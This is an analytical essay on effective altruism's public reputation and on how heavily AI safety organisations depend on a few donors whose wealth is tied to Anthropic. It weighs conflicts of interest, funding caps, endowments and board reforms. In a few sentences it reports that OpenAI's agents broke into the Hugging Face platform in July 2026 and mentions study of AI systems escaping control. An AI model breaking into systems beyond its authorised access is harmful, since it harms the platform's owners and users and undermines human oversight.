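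In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, the former diplomat Abi Olvera (2026) wrote that people were judging the movement by a loud minority who think AI will probably kill everyone, while most members stayed silent. Olvera pointed to less familiar projects, such as campaigns to build more housing and tests of sewage for new diseases, and argued that AI safety is becoming a separate movement. Olvera's evidence for how many members hold extreme views comes mostly from personal conversations. If the two movements do separate, both could benefit, since malaria charities would no longer have to defend predictions of extinction and AI researchers would no longer have to defend work on shrimp welfare.

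People with little sympathy for the administration have also criticised the movement. Gyauch-Lewis argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) that rich technologists embraced it because it justified their wealth. Williams objected in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that it had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines. Trump's allies, by contrast, accuse the movement of holding those companies back. Both complaints could be partly true, since some members work for AI companies and others campaign for stricter rules on them.

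Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. This is a fair description of much capacity building, but it fits poorly with Robinson's statement that global health still receives more than AI, although the share spent on insiders could still be rising. In December, the economist Elizabeth Scharpf added a more modest objection in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026), reminding members that they did not invent cost-effective philanthropy.

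### Who speaks for the movement

CEA had planned to improve the movement's reputation before the attacks began, but it was short of staff. It started 2025 with one full-time communications employee and hoped to have seven by December, but after five arrivals and three departures it ended with three. It redesigned the website, gained 15 per cent more followers on social media and published profiles of members. Robinson and Howie admitted that this work had not yet had much effect outside the movement. They had also cut back their work with outside spokespeople because it took up too much staff time.

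Robinson told AFP in November that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain them. He also said the movement was "on an up", citing attendance at EA Global in New York that October. Many attendees had probably known about effective altruism for years, so attendance is weak evidence of how outsiders responded to the attacks.

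The movement has no official leader. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP that this is a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". A single spokesperson could correct a false claim within hours, but would have to speak for people who disagree about AI, animals and politics. Critics could also blame the whole movement for that person's mistakes, as they did with Bankman-Fried. Several spokespeople for different causes would reduce this risk, though CEA would need a larger communications team to support them.

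## Concentrated funding and independence

Most of the organisations described so far depend, directly or through an intermediary, on a few very rich people. People who worry about this use "independence" to mean three things. An organisation has financial independence if it could survive the loss of any single donor. It has intellectual independence if its staff can publish conclusions that its donors dislike. An organisation that assesses AI companies also needs independence from the industry, which means that neither it nor its main donors profit when those companies do well.

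Concentrated funding and a lack of independence don't always go together. Suppose ten Anthropic employees each pay a tenth of an AI evaluator's budget. Any one of them could stop giving without forcing it to close, but all ten own shares that may lose value if the evaluator finds something alarming. The AI news site Transformer depends financially on its primary funder, Coefficient Giving, yet its article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* repeated an accusation that Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes no money from companies that develop frontier AI and currently takes none from their employees.

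### How much comes from one source

Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion, most of it from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). In October 2025 it acknowledged holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

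Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who studies technology culture, maps the groups that work on existential risk from AI and their funders. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 she had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, of which Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. Her October 2026 map shows a total of $2.879 billion, with about 71 per cent, or just over $2 billion, coming from Coefficient Giving.

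The new total adds past grants to projected ones, so it exceeds what funders have spent, possibly by a lot. Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk teams expected to grant about $1 billion in 2026 alone, and $52 million of its grant to Resolution depends on conditions that Resolution may not meet. Projected grants help show how much the field will rely on one funder next year, but they belong in a separate column.

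Economists often measure concentration by asking how many equally large suppliers would produce it. The same sum works for donors:

equivalent number of equal donors = 1 ÷ (sum of each donor's share, squared)

A share of 71 per cent adds 0.504 to the sum. Even if thousands of small donors gave the other 29 per cent, the answer would be just under 2. Coefficient Giving also advises other donors and has raised more than $300 million from them in the last few years, but that money was for global health and wellbeing. Its grants for catastrophic risks therefore probably depend on Moskovitz and Tuna even more than its total giving does.

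According to Jacobin's analysis of a public grants database, Coefficient Giving granted roughly $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that, or 58 per cent, went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development.

The total looks about right. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that his organisation was about a tenth of the size of the Gates Foundation in 2025, and that $40 billion would be four or five times the foundation's annual spending. Together, these comparisons put Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending between $800 million and $1 billion. Causeartist's *Coefficient Giving*, a directory entry, lists more than $1 billion. If that figure is correct and the $490 million is complete, the long-term share was slightly less than half.

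The split is harder to confirm because it depends on how the database labels each grant. Vaccine research, for example, could count as either global health or pandemic preparedness. But the capacity-building team alone granted more than $150 million that year, about as much as the database shows for global health, so long-term risk very likely received the larger share. In 2026 it should receive about half, if the catastrophic-risk teams grant the $1 billion they expected to.

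When one donor dominates a field, a small change in that donor's plans can do a lot of damage. *An update from Good Ventures* announced that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would leave a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants, and by default would not expand into new causes in the near term. Five per cent of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants would be $42 million, more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years. The Open Philanthropy employee who shared the news observed that Moskovitz still gave more to the employee's favourite causes than anyone else on the planet. That is a good reason not to resent him, but grantees that lose his funding still have to pay their staff.

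### Wealth tied to AI companies

Moskovitz and Tuna also own part of Anthropic. They moved a $500 million stake into a non-profit vehicle that reinvests the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Bass (2026), a hostile critic writing on X, claims that Good Ventures' shares are now worth more than $7.7 billion and make up most of its portfolio. The claim is unverified but not absurd. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists total assets of $7.94 billion in 2024. If the foundation itself holds the shares and its other assets have kept their value, a $7.7 billion stake would now be about half of its total assets.

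Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives the company's valuation as $1.5 trillion and says its seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity. Forbes estimated earlier in the year that each of them held about 1.8 per cent of the company. At the flotation value, their pledges would be worth about $150 billion, or somewhat less if the company has issued new shares since the estimate.

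Employees have made pledges too. The company says about half of them take part in donation matching, and it offered to match early employees' donations three to one, as Olson reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). An early employee who gave $1 million could direct $4 million to charity.

Some of Anthropic's own shares have also been promised. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline. If that baseline were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion could increase the fund's holding from $75 billion to about $158 billion. The holding would more than double while the company's value grew by half, so the fund's grantees would have an unusually large interest in the share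 price.

Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He bases this on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the public offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Donors would give $37 billion a year if they spent a tenth of that annually, or half as much if they spent a twentieth. Berger also stressed that Anthropic's donors are separate individuals, and that he has "basically no idea" how much they will give through Coefficient Giving.

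All this wealth could shrink quickly. The table shows what would happen if AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value. It also includes the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that controls OpenAI, because the foundation's stake is about as large as the Anthropic founders' pledges. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor valued that stake at about $130 billion.

| Source of money | Before the fall | After an 80% fall |
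|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures' Anthropic shares, by Bass's estimate | $7.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic's own fund, at 5% of the company | $75 billion | $15 billion |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | about $150 billion | about $30 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion | $26 billion |

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely such a fall was within two years. One cited an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, Anthropic's model, and said their own guess would have been higher if anything. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were both heavily exposed to AI. Another person suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled.

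That is reassuring only if a stall causes the crash. Chen noted that a government might shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival, in which case the danger would remain after much of the money had gone. A serious accident could have the same effect. Stan argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. Redwood Research, for example, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. If an incident like that made AI shares crash, investigators could lose funding when they had the most to investigate.

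Even after losing 80 per cent of its value, Anthropic's fund would hold twice as much as Coefficient Giving has ever given away. The charities most at risk are those that hire staff based on today's share price, as some Effective Ventures projects hired on promises from FTX. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, points out that, unlike in the FTX case, creditors could not reclaim donations of honestly earned shares, so charities would keep what they had already received.

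### The charge that the movement funds itself

Jacobin argues that effective altruism has become mainly a way to support a small community based around the tech industry. It says that most of the money from the movement's dominant funder goes to long-term causes, above all AI safety. It also says that AI safety fails the movement's own tests, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for it and AI is one of the least neglected subjects in economic history. It concludes that the money mostly supports conferences, think tanks and fellowships full of effective altruists.

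The 2025 figures support the first premise, but the second confuses AI with AI safety. Anthropic's valuation reflects how much investors expect to earn from selling AI, and is little evidence of how many people are trying to prevent a catastrophe. Similarly, pollution control can need donations even though oil companies are rich. Jacobin's point that some safety techniques also make models perform better is stronger, since companies have a commercial reason to pay for those themselves. The lack of a reliable plan is a weaker objection, because it may be a reason to look for one, and rules on what companies may release don't depend on solving the technical problem first.

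The third premise is partly true. The capacity-building team's $150 million made up about 31 per cent of the long-term total, if all of it fell within that total. Much of the rest paid for research and policy work, some of it by people with close ties to the movement. But a charity's staff are not necessarily its beneficiaries. A malaria charity pays its logistics managers to protect children, and a pandemic researcher's salary can be justified in the same way if the research makes an outbreak less likely. Berger says that many of his staff come from outside effective altruism. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest grant yet to the Against Malaria Foundation, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

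A stronger criticism is that funding decisions in this field are hard to check. If a children's charity wastes money, somebody may notice that the children haven't received anything, but nobody can see whether a fellowship has prevented a catastrophe. The only check is the judgement of people who are often former fellows, colleagues or friends of those they fund. Publishing the comparison studies that most training programmes have avoided would answer this criticism much better than moving some of the money to malaria work.

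### The charge that it is too close to AI companies

Williams argues that the movement can't restrain AI companies because it has grown too close to them, and wants humanists to take the lead instead. The argument holds only if people in the movement have ties to the companies, those ties change what these people fund or say, and no other part of the movement compensates for that change.

Anthropic's ties to effective altruism are not seriously disputed, and they go beyond the shares. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined. Three of them were recruiters. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, which it updated that February, requires some outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky,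 who led the update, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the non-profits best placed to do those reviews.

It is much harder to show that the ties change decisions. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder with a stake in Anthropic has a reason to avoid a group that wants to stop the company's work. But a funder without one might also refuse, for example because it thought protests were ineffective or a pause was unachievable. Elmore's case would be stronger if Coefficient Giving had turned down a range of groups that threaten Anthropic's profits while funding similar groups that don't.

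Several organisations have acted against the apparent interests of their donors. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher also advises on the ratings method. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* objects to this arrangement but concludes from three downgrades that the ratings "are not simply friendly". Two evaluators at Lightcone Commons, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, want governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, which would cost two of Lightcone Commons' backers, Tallinn and Moskovitz, a great deal of money. A third case is Transformer, which printed Elmore's accusation.

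Redwood's investigation is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. It examined OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so an embarrassing report could have helped Good Ventures' investment in Anthropic. A better test would be a Good Ventures-funded investigation of Anthropic that was equally critical.

These examples rule out the claim that donors control everything their grantees say, but they don't cover people who never apply for a grant because they expect a refusal, or who soften a report without being asked. One commenter on the EA Forum predicted that donors from AI companies would be reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds them". Such donors may support evaluations and technical research, which make AI companies look responsible, but give little to groups like PauseAI. The movement could then produce much honest work while the restraints that would cost AI companies the most receive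 little support.

This bias should be smaller for rules that apply to every company. A law that required all developers to be inspected would impose some costs on Anthropic, but it would also stop less careful competitors from undercutting it. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, thinks that evaluators paid by the industry will struggle to resist its competitive pressures unless the industry as a whole is held accountable. Even a shareholder could sincerely support such accountability. Shareholders would find it much harder to support a long pause in development, because it would reduce the value of every donor's shares at once.

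The humanist movement Williams proposes would also need money, and if it took a share of the new AI fortunes, it would face the same conflict. It could rely on small donations instead, but it would probably start with a much smaller budget.

### Did money choose the research agenda?

Sociologists and other scholars have asked how AI safety researchers came to study the problems they do. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues argued in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that overlapping communities built the field through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. An epistemic culture is a group's shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues also argued that recruitment and research reinforce each other, because the same institutions recruit people and teach them which questions matter.

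Another academic paper, Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, calls the sector "a philanthropic ecosystem at the forefront of AI". Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, so he knows the donors well, but the sector he describes also funds his organisation.

The claim that money shaped the agenda needs evidence that researchers changed their topics to suit funders, and that people with other sources of money would have chosen differently. It is plausible that researchers changed their topics, because a doctoral student who sees fellowships in interpretability and none in labour law has an incentive to choose interpretability. Coefficient Giving's own worry about blind spots also suggests that it knows its preferences affect what gets done.

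The best reply is that many of the ideas came before the money. Yudkowsky was warning about advanced AI in the 2000s, years before Open Philanthropy made its first large AI grants. A funder that already shares a community's concerns will support people who hold them, so we can't tell from a close match between grants and research topics which caused the other. Berger adds that recent incidents have made the early grants look prescient. AI agents did break into Hugging Face, which supports the decision to study AI systems that escape control, but not necessarily the balance between that subject and others.

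An ethnographer who attends meetings and interviews researchers can show how newcomers learn what the field respects, but can't observe how the field would have developed under another donor. A researcher could classify the more than 800 applications to the British government's alignment grant scheme by topic and compare them with the applications Coefficient Giving received in the same year. If the same topics dominated both, Coefficient Giving's preferences would be a less likely explanation for the field's focus on them, though applicants trained on its grants might have brought its priorities to the British scheme.

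### More donors

The most obvious remedy is to find more donors, and Coefficient Giving has tried. It changed its name partly to signal its growing work with other donors, as Berger explained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. It also divided its work into separate funds open to people who give more than $250,000 a year. The results so far are much better in global health than in AI safety.

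A new donor who follows Coefficient Giving's advice adds money but not a second opinion. If Coefficient Giving's staff reject a project, donors who rely on their advice won't fund it either. Manifund's regrantors and the evaluators at Lightcone Commons do more for intellectual independence because different people make the decisions, even if some of the money comes from the same fortunes.

More donors also bring little financial security if their wealth rises and falls together. Suppose *n* donors each give the same amount on average, their giving is equally volatile, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*. The volatility of the total, compared with relying on one donor for the same sum, is:

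relative volatility = √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

With ten donors whose fortunes are unrelated, funding is 32 per cent as volatile as it would be with one. If all ten hold AI shares and their fortunes have a correlation of 0.9, the figure is 95 per cent. Having ten Anthropic employees as donors therefore protects a charity better against one person's change of mind than against a fall in the share price. Donors could reduce the risk from a falling share price by selling some shares before promising grants, and charities could ask for the money in cash and keep larger reserves.

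An endowment would give a safety evaluator more independence. An evaluator with an annual budget of $10 million could fund itself from $250 million if it held a broad mix of investments and could safely spend 4 per cent a year. That would be a third of 1 per cent of Anthropic's new fund at the flotation value. Once the evaluator had the money, no donor could close it by withdrawing support. The donor would still have chosen which evaluator to endow, so a body representing several companies or a government would be a better funder.

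### Limits and refusals

Some organisations limit how much they take from one funder. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cap their support at 20 per cent of GiveWell's operating expenses, according to GiveWell (2017). GiveWell has enough other donors to operate under this cap, but a young AI safety charity usually doesn't. The table shows how a cap would affect a charity that gets 80 per cent of its funding from its main donor and $400,000 from others.

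| Limit on main donor's share | Most the main donor can give | Total budget |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1,600,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 50% | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| 20% | $100,000 | $500,000 |

A sudden cap of 20 per cent would protect the charity from a future shock, but it would immediately cut the charity's budget by three-quarters. It makes more sense to lower the limit over several years while the funder helps the charity find other donors. In 2017, Open Philanthropy aimed to provide less than half of CEA's budget, but eight years later it supplied 59 per cent of EV UK's income. GiveWell's limit covers only operating costs. Coefficient Giving also funds many of the charities GiveWell recommends, so losing its support would still greatly reduce GiveWell's influence.

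METR, which evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it was generally stricter than that in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policies on donations from those companies' employees.

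METR's rule is the clearest of these, but it can't remove every indirect tie. A foundation can hold AI shares without being an AI company, and Bass argues on these grounds that METR depends on Anthropic's success. His claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is greatly overstated, since owning shares in a company doesn't give the company control over a shareholder's grants. Stricter independence from industry can also reduce an evaluator's financial independence. As more philanthropic wealth comes from AI, an evaluator that refuses this money has fewer donors to choose from and may have to rely more heavily on each one.

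### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relevant family members, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers then recommend a response, such as telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or making the investigator withdraw. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and forbids them to trade in companies on a restricted list.

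These rules are sensible, and stricter than the movement's past practice often was. Nick Beckstead's investigation of a charity he helped to govern would now normally require at least some safeguard. But the policy still permits board service like Eli Rose's at EV UK under certain conditions. It also defines a conflict in terms of an individual's private interests, so it does not address the possibility that everyone at Coefficient Giving advises a foundation whose wealth depends on Anthropic. Recusing individual staff members would not solve that problem.

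Coefficient Giving has taken one step on the institutional problem. In October 2026 it announced that it would immediately donate to the Against Malaria Foundation any shares it receives from its occasional investments in for-profit companies that do AI safety or biosecurity work. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says this is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent". A malaria charity is a suitable recipient because it has no say in AI policy. The foundation warned its supporters that the gift would not produce cash for some time.

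The rule applies to future equity, so it appears not to cover Good Ventures' existing Anthropic shares. Selling those shares would do more for independence than any of the disclosure rules. Moskovitz and Tuna might lose a large gain that could otherwise go to charity, and a fast sale might be impossible or expensive. They could still publish a timetable and put an independent manager in charge of the sale. Until the shares are sold, Coefficient Giving could at least report the size of the holding beside each grant to an organisation that assesses Anthropic.

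### Outside trustees and members' votes

Outside trustees can separate the people who supply money from those who decide how to use it. Anthropic has tried a version of this, in which public shareholders share in its profits while a trust with a duty to the company's mission elects most of the board. *Neela Hummel on Anthropic* (How Is Incorruptible Going?, 2026) records that Hummel, a financial planner, welcomed this as a separation of "economics and stewardship". But trustees may come from the same circle as everyone else involved. Zach Robinson, for example, who now runs CEA, was among the trust's first trustees.

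Anthropic's charitable fund is less separate from the company. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned company rather than a charity so that the fund could switch between donations and direct payments to people. The promise not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving is useful, but it wouldn't stop the fund from preferring a research institute friendly to Anthropic over a hostile one. An outside committee with the final say on grants to AI evaluators would fix this and keep most of the fund's flexibility.

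The projects that left Effective Ventures got their own boards, but 80,000 Hours filled several of its seats with insiders. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have been legally separate since 2017, but Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's. A charity that wants an outside view could reserve two board seats for people who have never worked for its main funder or any of that funder's other grantees.

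The movement has hardly tried letting its members vote. EA Forum users have voted on how to divide small donation funds, but this gave them no power over a large funder's budget. A fair vote would be hard to organise because the movement has no agreed list of members. If anyone with a forum account could vote, a few hundred employees of an AI company could outnumber the regular users who disagreed with them. Moskovitz and Tuna would also not have to follow the result. Electing one or two members of CEA's board would be easier to try. Everyone who had attended a conference or completed a course before the election was announced could vote. Those trustees couldn't make a donor stay, but they could ask in a board meeting what CEA would do if the donor left.
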